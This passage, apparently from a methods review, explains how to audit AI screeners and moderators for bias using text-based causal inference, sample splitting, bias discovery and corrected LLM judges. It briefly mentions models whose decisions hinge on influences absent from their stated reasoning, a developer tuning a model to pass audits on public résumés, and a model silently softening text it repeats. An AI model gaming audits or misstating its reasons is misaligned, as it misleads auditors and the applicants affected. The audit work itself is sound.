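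Imai and Nakamura tested GPI on 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians written by Llama 3. The treatment was the presence of "military", "veteran" or "army", and the hidden confounders were topic and sentiment. GPI had less bias than the methods of Pryzant and colleagues and of Gui and Veitch, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Its estimates were more precise with activations recorded while the model repeated the texts than with those from when it first wrote them. But every method, including GPI, did poorly when the treatment and the confounder were topics that shared many words. In that case, GPI's propensity scores for the untreated texts fell close to zero, so a researcher could at least notice the problem.

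They also reanalyzed an experiment by Fong and Grimmer in which 1,886 people rated real candidates' biographies from 0 to 100. Only 7% of the 5,291 ratings were of biographies that mentioned military service.

| Method | Effect of military background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPI | 4.9 points | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Pryzant and colleagues | −4.3 points | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| Gui and Veitch | 45.7 points | 33.7 to 57.7 |

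An effect of nearly 46 points on a 100-point scale is implausible, and all the propensity scores from the older methods were below 0.01 or above 0.99. GPI's estimate is plausible and agrees with the positive association in the original analysis, but it can't be checked because the true effect is unknown. Tierney and Volfovsky worked on both of the critical tests described earlier, so this result adds independent evidence against the older methods.

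GPI was designed for randomized experiments. In a log, something outside the text can affect the decision, for example if a platform uses a stricter model for posts that users have reported, or shows the model the author's history.

The activations also come from the model that wrote or repeated the text, not from the moderator under audit. An auditor could have Llama 3 repeat logged posts, but its last-token activations might omit a detail that affects the moderator's decision. Llama 3 might also refuse to repeat abusive posts or soften their wording without notice.

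### When to query and when to adjust

An auditor who can query the moderator will usually do better by altering posts and rerunning them. Each altered post supplies a comparison that the log may lack, and people can read both versions to see what else changed. Tierney and colleagues used readers' ratings to check their edited texts and discarded about 6% because the edits had changed humility in the wrong direction. Model rewrites also have side effects, although rewriting twice can cancel those that are the same in both directions. A regulator that can demand either a log or access to the model should therefore ask for access first.

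An auditor who cannot query the model has to rely on adjustment, which can correct only for differences that appear in the data. Suppose a moderation model's decisions depend on the author's record but not on profanity. The model removes 50% of posts by repeat offenders and 20% of posts by everyone else. Repeat offenders write 20% of profane posts and 20% of clean posts. The platform sends the model every profane post and every post by a repeat offender, but only 5% of the clean posts by other people.

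| Posts in the log | Share by repeat offenders | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Profane | 20% | 26% |
| Clean | 83% | 45% |

Profanity appears to lower the chance of removal by 19 percentage points, although it has no effect. If the two groups of authors write similar posts, even a perfect representation of the text cannot correct this bias, because it comes from the author's record. Lin and colleagues' method does not address it either, since it assumes that all the confounding is in the text.

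If the model saw only the text and the same version made every decision, this kind of selection would not bias a comparison between posts that are otherwise alike. It would still change which posts the estimate describes, and it could remove the clean posts needed for comparison. An auditor requesting a log should therefore also ask for any other input the model received with each post, the model version, and the rule that selected posts for the model to review.

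## Finding unknown influences without testing them on the same data

An auditor who tests names, dialects or swear words has already decided what to look for. Discrimination law provides a list of traits to start from, but a model can also respond to features that nobody would think to list. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found two effects that swapping names would have missed: one model approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when the wording was formal, and another selected applicants for interviews 4.0 points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

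*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) reports that an automated search found biased prompts too subtle for people, or a language model working alone, to devise easily. The search also found biases in models that developers had already tried to correct.

An auditor can look for unknown influences by searching past decisions for patterns or by asking another model for suggestions. Either way, the auditor has to test each feature on data that wasn't used to find it.

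### Why the same data can't do both jobs

Researchers rarely know the codebook function $g$ before seeing their texts. They read a sample or fit a model, then choose categories that seem to matter. Egami and colleagues show that if researchers then estimate effects on the same texts, the quantity they estimate depends on who happened to get which treatment.

In their example, the researcher treats two of four people at random, and the outcome is the text of each person's answer to an open-ended question.

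| | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidate's morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

Suppose the researcher makes one category for each topic that comes up and compares the two groups. There are six ways to choose the two treated people.

| People treated | Topics that come up | Estimated effect on talk of morals |
|---|---|---|
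| 1 and 2 | Morals, immigration | +100 points |
| One from each pair (four ways) | All four | +50 points |
| 3 and 4 | Taxes, polarization | No such category |

The true effect on talk of morals is 50 points, because the treatment makes two of the four people mention them. If the researcher had fixed all four categories in advance, the last row would give an estimate of zero, and the six estimates would average exactly 50. But when the researcher takes the categories from the answers, the last row gives no estimate. Bias and variance describe how an estimate behaves over repeated randomizations, so they are undefined when some randomizations don't produce the estimate.

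The problem also arises when the text is the treatment, because the features that seem to raise ratings depend on which readers got which texts. A model can read every text, so an audit may not need to divide texts among readers. But the auditor still has only one sample of résumés and one set of partly random answers, and a new sample or a new run might have suggested different features.

Even if every draw suggested the same features, the auditor would still risk overfitting. Suppose a screener ignores 200 unrelated features of a résumé, and the auditor estimates the effect of each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. About ten will look significant at the 5% level, and the largest apparent effect will typically be close to 6 points. On new résumés, that feature's estimate would fall back toward zero. Egami and colleagues consider the danger greater with texts than with other data,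 because texts have so many possible features and people easily justify a pattern after seeing it.

### Splitting the sample

Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the texts at random into a training set, for finding features, and a test set, for estimating their effects. The researcher sets the test set aside before doing anything else, even cleaning the text. In the training set, the researcher can try any number of definitions, name the features and check the names by reading examples. The researcher then fixes $g$, the names and the analysis plan, and uses the test set once. Afterwards, the researcher checks that the names fit the test texts but can no longer change the names.

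Egami and colleagues had to repeat an experiment to keep to this rule. They asked 1,299 people how the government should treat a man who had entered the United States illegally, and sorted the answers into topics, which they labelled as prison, deportation or permission to stay. The answers held back for testing showed that some labels were wrong. Relabelling the topics after seeing those answers would have defeated the purpose of holding them back, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new people, and two researchers labelled the topics independently before opening the test set.

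Splitting the data also reduces precision. If a share $s$ of the data goes into the test set, the standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{s}$. An even split, which Egami and colleagues suggest as a default, therefore raises the smallest effect a study can reliably detect by 41%. The loss can be much smaller when there is plenty of data. Their study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used only 10% of the complaints for discovery, which raises the standard error by about 5%.

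### Discovery in studies of voters

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, had earlier split their data into training and test sets to find out what voters like in a candidate's biography. Their experiment, which Imai and Nakamura later reanalyzed, used 1,246 anonymized Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates. Of the 5,303 ratings, 2,651 went into the training set and 2,652 into the test set.

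They found the features with a model called the supervised Indian buffet process. It gives each text a list of features that are either on or off, much as each diner at a buffet takes some dishes and leaves others. If $Z_i$ is the list for text $i$, the model assumes

$$X_i \sim N(Z_i A,\ \sigma_X^2 I), \qquad Y_i \sim N(Z_i \beta,\ \tau^{-1}),$$

where $X_i$ represents the words, $Y_i$ is the rating, $A$ describes how each feature changes the wording, and $\beta$ describes how it changes the rating. Fitting both parts together favors features that help explain the text and the response. Ordinary topic models are less suitable because their topic shares add up to one. A biography can't contain more about military service without containing less about something else, so the effect of one topic has no clear meaning.

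In the test set, Fong and Grimmer inferred each biography's features from its words alone. If they had used the ratings too, a high rating would have counted as evidence that the biography had a popular feature.

| Feature found in the training set | Effect in the test set | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military service (first version) | +3.21 points | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Military service (second version) | +4.00 points | 1.53 to 6.45 |
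| Advanced degree | +2.43 points | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | −2.26 points | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal experience | −2.34 points | −4.28 to −0.29 |

Some of the ten features were harder to name. The top words for one included "fraternity", "phi" and "delta" but also "air force" and "reserve". The paper claimed that randomly assigning texts was enough to identify these effects. Its proof assumed that the discovered features captured everything in the text that readers responded to, an assumption Fong and Grimmer dropped in their later work on unmeasured treatments.

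In that later work, Fong and Grimmer applied an extended version of the method to Donald Trump's tweets from February to October 2017. The polling company YouGov had asked people to rate the tweets, and reported the results by party on a scale from −200 to 200. Fong and Grimmer used two thirds of the data for discovery and one third for estimation. They kept all the ratings of a tweet on the same side of the split, so they never used the same tweet both to find a feature and to test it. They fitted 45 versions of the model and chose the one with the most interesting features, which would have risked overfitting without a separate test set.

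Tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored 45 points lower among Democrats, 32 lower among independents and 19 lower even among Republicans. These tweets were also less likely to be positive in sentiment, but after Fong and Grimmer adjusted for that, they still scored 15 points lower among Republicans. Tweets about the protests during the national anthem scored above average in all three groups. Another feature mixed Trump's economic record with his support for Luther Strange, a Senate candidate in Alabama, so its effect can't be attributed to either subject alone.

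### Searching for biases a model doesn't mention

Arcuschin and colleagues automated both the discovery and the testing of features that change a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

For each task, they sorted the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications and proposed concepts that might affect a decision, such as religion or tone. It did not see any decisions, so chance patterns in them could not influence its proposals. A second model then wrote two versions of each test application, one that promoted the concept and one that reduced or removed it. A third model checked the versions for unintended changes. This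 check eliminated 42% of the candidate concepts.

Arcuschin and colleagues had the audited model decide on both versions and compared the decisions using McNemar's test. They corrected for the number of tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of concepts tested. With 50 concepts, each needs a $p$-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

They began with 20 applications per cluster and doubled the number at each stage, stopping early if the evidence was strong enough. The threshold at stage $s$ was

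$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha'$ is the corrected significance level, $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the matching cutoff on the normal curve, and $t_s$ is the share of the applications used so far. If $\alpha'$ is 0.001, a concept needs a $p$-value below about 0.000003 to stop at the halfway point. The pipeline also dropped concepts that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the calls.

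The pipeline reported 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. Every gender effect favored women and every race effect favored minority applicants, as Karvonen and Marks had found. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

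Some of the 52 results repeat the same finding. The hiring results include six versions of the gender concept, some of which changed pronouns and others first names, and GPT-4.1's preference for women appears three times. The correction also applies only within each run of the pipeline, and there were 21 combinations of model and task. If each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one run would contain one, which is far too few to explain the results.

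Strict correction makes small effects harder to find. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that the smallest effect a test with 1,600 pairs can reliably detect rises from 3.1 points at the 5% level to 4.6 points at the 0.1% level, if the decision differs in 20% of pairs. An auditor who wants a list of leads could instead limit the expected share of false positives among the reported results. If the auditor tests 100 concepts, the standard method for doing this would accept ten concepts with $p$-values below 0.005, while Bonferroni would require each $p$-value to be below 0.0005. The looser rule makes sense if the auditor will retest the leads on new applications, but Bonferroni is safer if the result will be used in a public accusation without a retest.

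### Why a third of the published intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues report that 35 of the 52 detected biases (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test. The other 17 aren't necessarily noise, because the intervals use the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups, while the test compares two versions of the same application.

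Suppose a model approves 70 of 1,000 applications only with the concept and 30 only without it. It makes the same decision on both versions of the other 900, and its approval rates are 52% and 48%. The effect is 4 points. Treating the versions as separate groups gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.48 \times 0.52}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.022$$

and an interval from −0.4 to 8.4 points. The correct standard error for pairs depends on the share of pairs with different decisions, $d$, and the effect, $\Delta$:

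$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.04^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.010.$$

The interval is then 2.1 to 5.9 points. The independent-groups formula counts differences between strong and weak applicants as noise, even though each applicant appears in both groups.

The published $p$-values allow a rough correction, because an effect divided by the normal score for its $p$-value approximates the standard error of the paired comparison.

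| Model and task | Change to the application | Effect in points | Published interval | Approximate paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 | 2.9 to 5.9 |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish language ability | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
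| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 2.1 to 6.5 |

GPT-4.1's preference for women in the loan task has a published interval from −0.9 to 4.2 points. Because this preference passed the corrected test, its paired interval should be no wider than about 0.6 to 2.8 points. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the 52, so the 67% figure is not evidence that the other third are false.

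The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict tests screen out borderline results. This screening makes the number of biases a lower bound, but it tends to inflate the estimated sizes of those that remain, as stopping a test at significance does. Although the pipeline draws concepts from 30 applications and tests them almost entirely on other data, it uses the same data to choose which concepts to report and to measure their effects. An auditor who needs an accurate size should measure each reported effect again on new applications.

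### Filtering on the model's stated reasons

The pipeline drops a concept if it is cited as a reason in more than 30% of the model's ordinary answers, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes. This suits a search for unmentioned influences, but a concept missing from the results may still have a large effect on decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in the admissions task, largely because the first filter removed 87% of the concepts. Grok's answers often mentioned an applicant's background, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the filter tended to count such remarks as reasons.

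Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favor or penalize certain applicants without saying so. The pipeline detected 85% of these biases and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because the filter misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the planted concept.

The model writes its reasons after reading the altered application, so the alteration can change the reasons as well as the decision. Filtering individual pairs by their reasons could therefore produce an apparent average effect when there is none. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs of original and altered applications, mentioning a minority religion turns 60 rejections into approvals and 60 approvals into rejections, for an average effect of zero. The reasons mention religion in 40 of the new approvals and in none of the other pairs. If the auditor drops those 40 pairs,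 20 new approvals and 60 new rejections remain, and religion appears to lower the approval rate by about 4 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this error by keeping or dropping whole concepts. Still, an auditor who wants to know what affects decisions should first test every concept, then report each one's effect and how often the model mentioned it.

### Letting the decisions suggest the features

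A generator that proposes possible influences without access to the decisions can miss unexpected ones. Outcome-guided methods instead search the decisions for patterns, as Fong and Grimmer did with ratings.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings. Feldman and colleagues used the same kind of tool for steering. Here, a regression selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model names each feature by comparing texts where it is active with texts where it is inactive. Across news headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 hypotheses produced this way were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three alternative methods.

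Movva and colleagues also calculate how much a poor name can cost. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the autoencoder's feature, and $S(\hat Z)$ the same difference for the concept in its name. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}.$$

Recall and precision measure how well the name matches the feature. Suppose interview rates differ by 15 percentage points between résumés with and without a feature. If recall and precision are both at least 90%, and the feature and the named concept are each absent from at least 80% of résumés, the gap for the named concept can differ from the gap for the feature by at most $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, or 12.5 points. The gap for the named concept could then be as small as 2.5 points.

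A feature that predicts a decision need not cause it, so *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adjusts for known confounders when selecting features. A confounder can also hide a real cause from a search for correlations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its features from an autoencoder trained on other texts. The features are therefore fixed in advance rather than selected by outcome, but many more of them have to be tested together.

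Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search for the single feature with the greatest effect, which they call the maximally influential feature. They first predict the outcome from the context, $X$, and from the part of the text that should stay the same, $R$. For a résumé, these could be the job and the applicant's qualifications. They then train a function $f$ that scores each text $A$ between almost 0 and almost 1, choosing it to maximize

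$$E\big[f(A, X)\,\{Y - m(R, X)\}\big],$$

where $m(R, X)$ is the predicted outcome. The function gives high scores to résumés that do better than their qualifications predict. The auditor compares high-scoring and low-scoring résumés to work out what the feature is.

In one test, Wibisono and Wang simulated an outcome that depended only on how formal online comments were. On new comments, the learned feature scored 1.4 on a version of this measure, compared with 2.0 for a perfect division into formal and informal comments and 0.24 for the best division by topic. Dividing by topic did poorly because people write both formally and informally about the same subjects.

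The search can overfit badly if the data aren't split. Suppose a screener interviewed a random half of a set of equally qualified applicants. A flexible enough $f$ could learn to give high scores to exactly the applicants who were interviewed. The feature would appear to fully determine the decisions in the training data but wouldn't help predict decisions in new data. Wibisono and Wang's formula for uncertainty therefore requires separate data. It covers uncertainty about the value of the feature the search found, but not about whether a stronger feature exists.

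Their method also depends on separating what a text says from how it says it. In their tests, two existing numerical summaries of writing style, which should not reveal a text's subject, still predicted whether a review was about food or drink with at least 96% accuracy. A search for writing styles that influence a model's decisions could therefore detect an applicant's occupation instead.

Outcome-guided search works best as a source of hypotheses for a new experiment. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues recommend using it this way in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024), where they used a neural network to find phrases linked to censorship on the Chinese platform Weibo. The network recovered several phrases already known to trigger censorship, but they warn that its estimates are causal only under strong assumptions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) combines search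 and experiment. It proposes explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, then filters them by testing altered replies, which left six candidate biases. An auditor with query access can do the same with a résumé screener, and can add suggestions from people and a model that hasn't seen the decisions.

### What fresh data can't repair

New decisions from a model cost little, so an auditor can usually use separate data for discovery and estimation. Testing 50 features on 1,000 new applications takes 100,000 calls, far more than a survey could normally pay people to read. But applications can still be scarce. If an employer provides only 600 résumés, using 300 for discovery reduces precision as much as it would in a study of people. All versions of a résumé should also stay on the same side of the split, as the ratings of each tweet did.

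Testing a feature's effect on a new sample will not reveal that the feature has the wrong name. If an auditor calls a feature "formal tone" but it detects long sentences, the effect will still appear in new résumés. The auditor can check the name by giving only the name to people who haven't seen the results and asking them to pick out the texts it describes.

Fresh data also repeats any aliasing in the altered versions, so more pairs written the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of effects. In one loan application from Arcuschin and colleagues' study, the casual version said the applicant had been "pretty good about handling my money", while the formal one said "diligently managing my finances" and called the vacation that the loan would pay for "much-needed". These changes make the applicant sound more careful and the loan more justified, so the effect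 may not come from tone alone. The Spanish version of one résumé added experience in translating documents, which is itself a qualification.

A larger test set also doesn't help find the influence of a concept that nobody proposed. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task with five random seeds on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias in all five runs but a preference for proficient English in only four. Their tables use the same mark for a concept that failed the test and one that the generator never proposed for that model, so the mark doesn't show that the concept had no influence. Running the generator several times, with different models and sample applications, would produce a wider range of concepts to test.

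A test set also loses its value when auditors keep using it. If 20 audits each use the same résumés to test a different feature that has no effect, about one will find a result significant at the 5% level by chance. An auditor who revises a feature after seeing the test results is using the test set as training data. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks, so their matching results on race and gender don't show that the effects extend to other applicants. The résumés are also public, so a developer could tune a model to pass audits that use them. A regulator that audits the same screener every year should keep its test applications private and replace them each time.

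## When the model's own text is what must be measured

A screener that answers "interview" or "reject" gives the auditor an outcome that needs no interpretation. Many models write prose instead. They summarize applicants for a recruiter, explain to a user why a post came down, or answer half of a request and leave out the rest. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, point out that the usual average treatment effect has no meaning for such texts, because nobody can subtract one document from another. The auditor first has to apply a codebook function $g$ to each text, which might score 1 if an explanation names the rule that the post broke and 0 if it doesn't. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the texts the model writes with and without the feature under study, the effect is

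$$\theta(g) = E[g(Y(1)) - g(Y(0))].$$

The measured effect depends on the coding rule. Suppose a model answers every medical question but leaves out the dosage in 20% of its replies to one group and 5% of its replies to another. Counting only complete refusals shows no gap, while also counting these omissions as partial refusals shows a gap of 15 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted a dismissal of an applicant's religion as a stated reason but did not count a bare mention of the religion.

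### What changes in a summary when the name changes

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 summaries of synthetic résumés, each matched to a real job posting. Every résumé appeared under eight names that signaled different combinations of race and gender. The prompt asked for three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant's experience fitted the job.

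On average, the names made almost no difference. Mean length varied between groups by at most 0.71 tokens, and mean sentiment by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also stayed largely the same, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed a lot, mainly in the three open models. In one pair for a chief executive job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and a classifier scored the sentence 0.08 out of 1 for agency. Under a Black man's name, Llama wrote of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and the sentence scored 0.90. A recruiter might see a much smaller difference, and the study did not have hiring professionals check the scores.

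Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often an applicant's highest and lowest ratings under the eight names differed by at least 2 points. Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the rating model read | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | Rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

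Some racial groups scored consistently higher than others when the rating models read the résumés. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group averages no longer differed detectably, but ratings of the same applicant varied more. An audit of group averages would miss this instability, much of which has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap strongly changed the fourth sentence, the sentence also changed strongly when the model repeated the task with the same name. An auditor can therefore find most of the unstable cases by running each résumé twice with the same name.

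*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found average differences in summaries far more often for race than for gender. Summaries by the model Mixtral 8x7B differed significantly by race in 16.76% of tests, while every model showed few or no gender differences. This percentage counts significant tests, so it doesn't measure how large the differences were.

### How a judge's errors create a disparity

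These studies used software to code the text, and the software, or judge, is now often another language model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests in one dialect more often than the same requests in another, and the true refusal rate is 10% in both. The judge correctly flags 90% of the refusals in both dialects, but it wrongly flags 2% of the other replies in the first dialect and 8% in the second. Perhaps the chatbot adds more warnings to its answers in the second dialect, and the judge misclassifies some of them as refusals.

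If $p$ is the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals the judge catches and $f$ the share of other replies it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

This gives $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 10.8\%$ for the first dialect and $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.08 \times 0.90 = 16.2\%$ for the second. The judge classifies 94.5% of the replies correctly, yet it produces a gap of 5.4 points where none exists. The same errors can also hide a real gap. If the chatbot refused 16% of requests in the first dialect and 10% in the second, the measured rates would be 16.1% and 16.2%. Collecting more replies would not correct the measured gap in either case.

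Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show when a researcher can use a model's labels in a regression. If the label is the outcome, the estimated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the explanatory variables. The estimate is unbiased if the errors are unrelated to those variables, which high accuracy does not guarantee. The bias is more complicated when the label is an explanatory variable, for example when an auditor asks whether warmer summaries lead to more interviews. Even purely random errors can then shrink the estimate.

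The choice of judge can change the conclusion. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to later stock returns. Some combinations of model and prompt gave effects in opposite directions. A vendor could exploit this by trying judges until one shows no disparity. Agreement between several judges is only weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes.

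### Correcting the judge with hand-coded texts

The remedy is to have people code a random subsample and use it to estimate the judge's errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. For each text $i$, it constructs a corrected code

$$\tilde C_i = \hat C_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(C_i - \hat C_i).$$

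Here $C_i$ is the human code, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that text for hand-coding. $\hat C_i$ is a prediction of the human code from the judge's label and other information, such as the dialect. The auditor trains the prediction model on hand-coded texts, leaving out the part of the data that contains text $i$, and then compares the average $\tilde C_i$ between groups or uses $\tilde C_i$ as the outcome in a regression.

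Because $R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 for every text, the two $\hat C_i$ terms cancel on average and leave the human code. The estimate is therefore right in large samples no matter how bad the judge is, and a better judge only makes it more precise.

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 replies in each dialect and hand-codes 500 of each, so $\pi_i = 0.05$. The simplest prediction is the judge's own label. Among the 500 replies in the second dialect, the coders would typically find 36 wrongly flagged replies and 5 missed refusals. The judge's count is therefore 31 too high, or 6.2% of the sample, and subtracting this from the judge's rate of 16.2% gives 10%. In the first dialect, 9 false flags and 5 misses lower the judge's rate by 0.8 points, also to 10%.

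With the hand codes alone, the standard error of the gap would be 1.9 points. Adding the judge's labels reduces it to 1.5, and a prediction that accounts for the judge's different error rates in the two dialects reduces it to about 1.3. Reaching 1.3 without the judge would take about 1,100 hand-coded replies in each dialect.

The auditor has to know every $\pi_i$, and none can be zero. Coding only the replies that the judge flagged would set $\pi_i$ to zero for the rest, and the coders would never see the refusals that the judge missed. The auditor can still code 20% of the flagged replies and 2% of the rest, because the formula gives more weight to replies that were less likely to be selected. The method treats the human codes as correct, so coders who are biased against a dialect will bias the corrected estimate. Where a reply makes sense on its own, the coders should see it without the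 request that reveals the dialect.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. Its basic form averages a model's predictions over a large set of texts, then adds the average difference between human codes and predictions in a small hand-coded set. This is essentially the calculation in the dialect example with the judge's raw labels. Design-based supervised learning also uses the hand codes to improve the predictions and allows texts to have different chances of being selected for hand-coding.

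In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on 18 real datasets. Seventeen of these involved estimating how common each category was, and the table shows four of those datasets. Each had about 500 texts, 100 of them hand-coded. Bias and typical error (root mean squared error) are in percentage points, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

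| Task | Accuracy of model labels | Bias, labels alone | Coverage, labels alone | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, hand codes alone | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

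The correction reduced the bias to 0.1 points or less in all four tasks. When the labels were poor, as they were for toxicity, the corrected estimates were little better than estimates from the hand codes alone. In the emotion task, the uncorrected estimates had a slightly smaller typical error (2.9 points) than the corrected ones, but the uncorrected intervals did not contain the true value a third of the time.

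Ludwig and colleagues got similar results when models labelled the topics of bills in the US Congress. They drew samples of 5,000 bills, used existing human codes for 250 of them to estimate the bias in the regression coefficient, and subtracted it. Uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, but the correction made them close to unbiased for every model and prompt. Corrected estimates also had a smaller average error than estimates from the 250 human codes alone. The correction also worked with 125 human codes. Because all corrected estimates are of the same quantity, a vendor gains little by searching for a favorable prompt.

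Some outcomes, such as the warmth of a summary, may have no code that everyone would accept as correct. An auditor could define warmth as whatever one judge reports, but Ludwig and colleagues object that this avoids the question of what the concept means. The result could also change with the next model. They recommend comparing the judge's codes with those of experts to see where and why the two sets disagree.

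### Finding out what changed in the text

An auditor may not know in advance which features of the text to code. Modarressi and colleagues start by testing whether the treatment changed the texts at all. They train a classifier to predict which group each text came from, then test it on new texts. If its accuracy is higher than it is when the group labels are shuffled, the texts differ. In a name-swap audit, the auditor would first have to remove names and pronouns from the summaries, because the classifier could otherwise use them to identify the group.

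A language model then proposes themes that might distinguish the groups, with a scale for each, and a person scores separate texts on those scales without knowing which group each text came from. Finally, Modarressi and colleagues measure how complete the description is by comparing how well the themes alone predict the group with how well an unrestricted classifier does. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the unrestricted classifier 70% and the themes 65%, the themes capture three quarters of the predictable difference. In a test on two groups of academic abstracts, which did not involve a randomized treatment, a few themes captured almost all of the predictable difference.

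Wibisono and Wang instead search for the largest effect, as they did for features of the input. The result is a scoring function that they call the maximally contrasting feature:

$$g^* = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \theta(g).$$

They limit the scores to between 0 and 1, because otherwise multiplying a score by 100 would make its effect 100 times larger. Their method can also adjust for confounders, so it could compare medical notes that doctors wrote with and without an AI tool even if the doctors chose when to use it. But the feature that changes most may not matter most to the reader. For example, a name might greatly change a summary's length and only slightly change how likely it is to mention leadership, while recruiters respond only to the mention of leadership.

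### When a person reads the recommendation

The model's text may in turn affect the recruiter who reads it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the analysis excluded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In each of the remaining 1,526 scenarios, the participant therefore chose two men from one racial group and one from the other.

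The researchers simulated the recommendations so that they could control the amount of bias. In the moderate conditions, the recommendations favored White candidates at a rate taken from tests of three real models. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
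| One White and one non-White candidate | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favored White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favored non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

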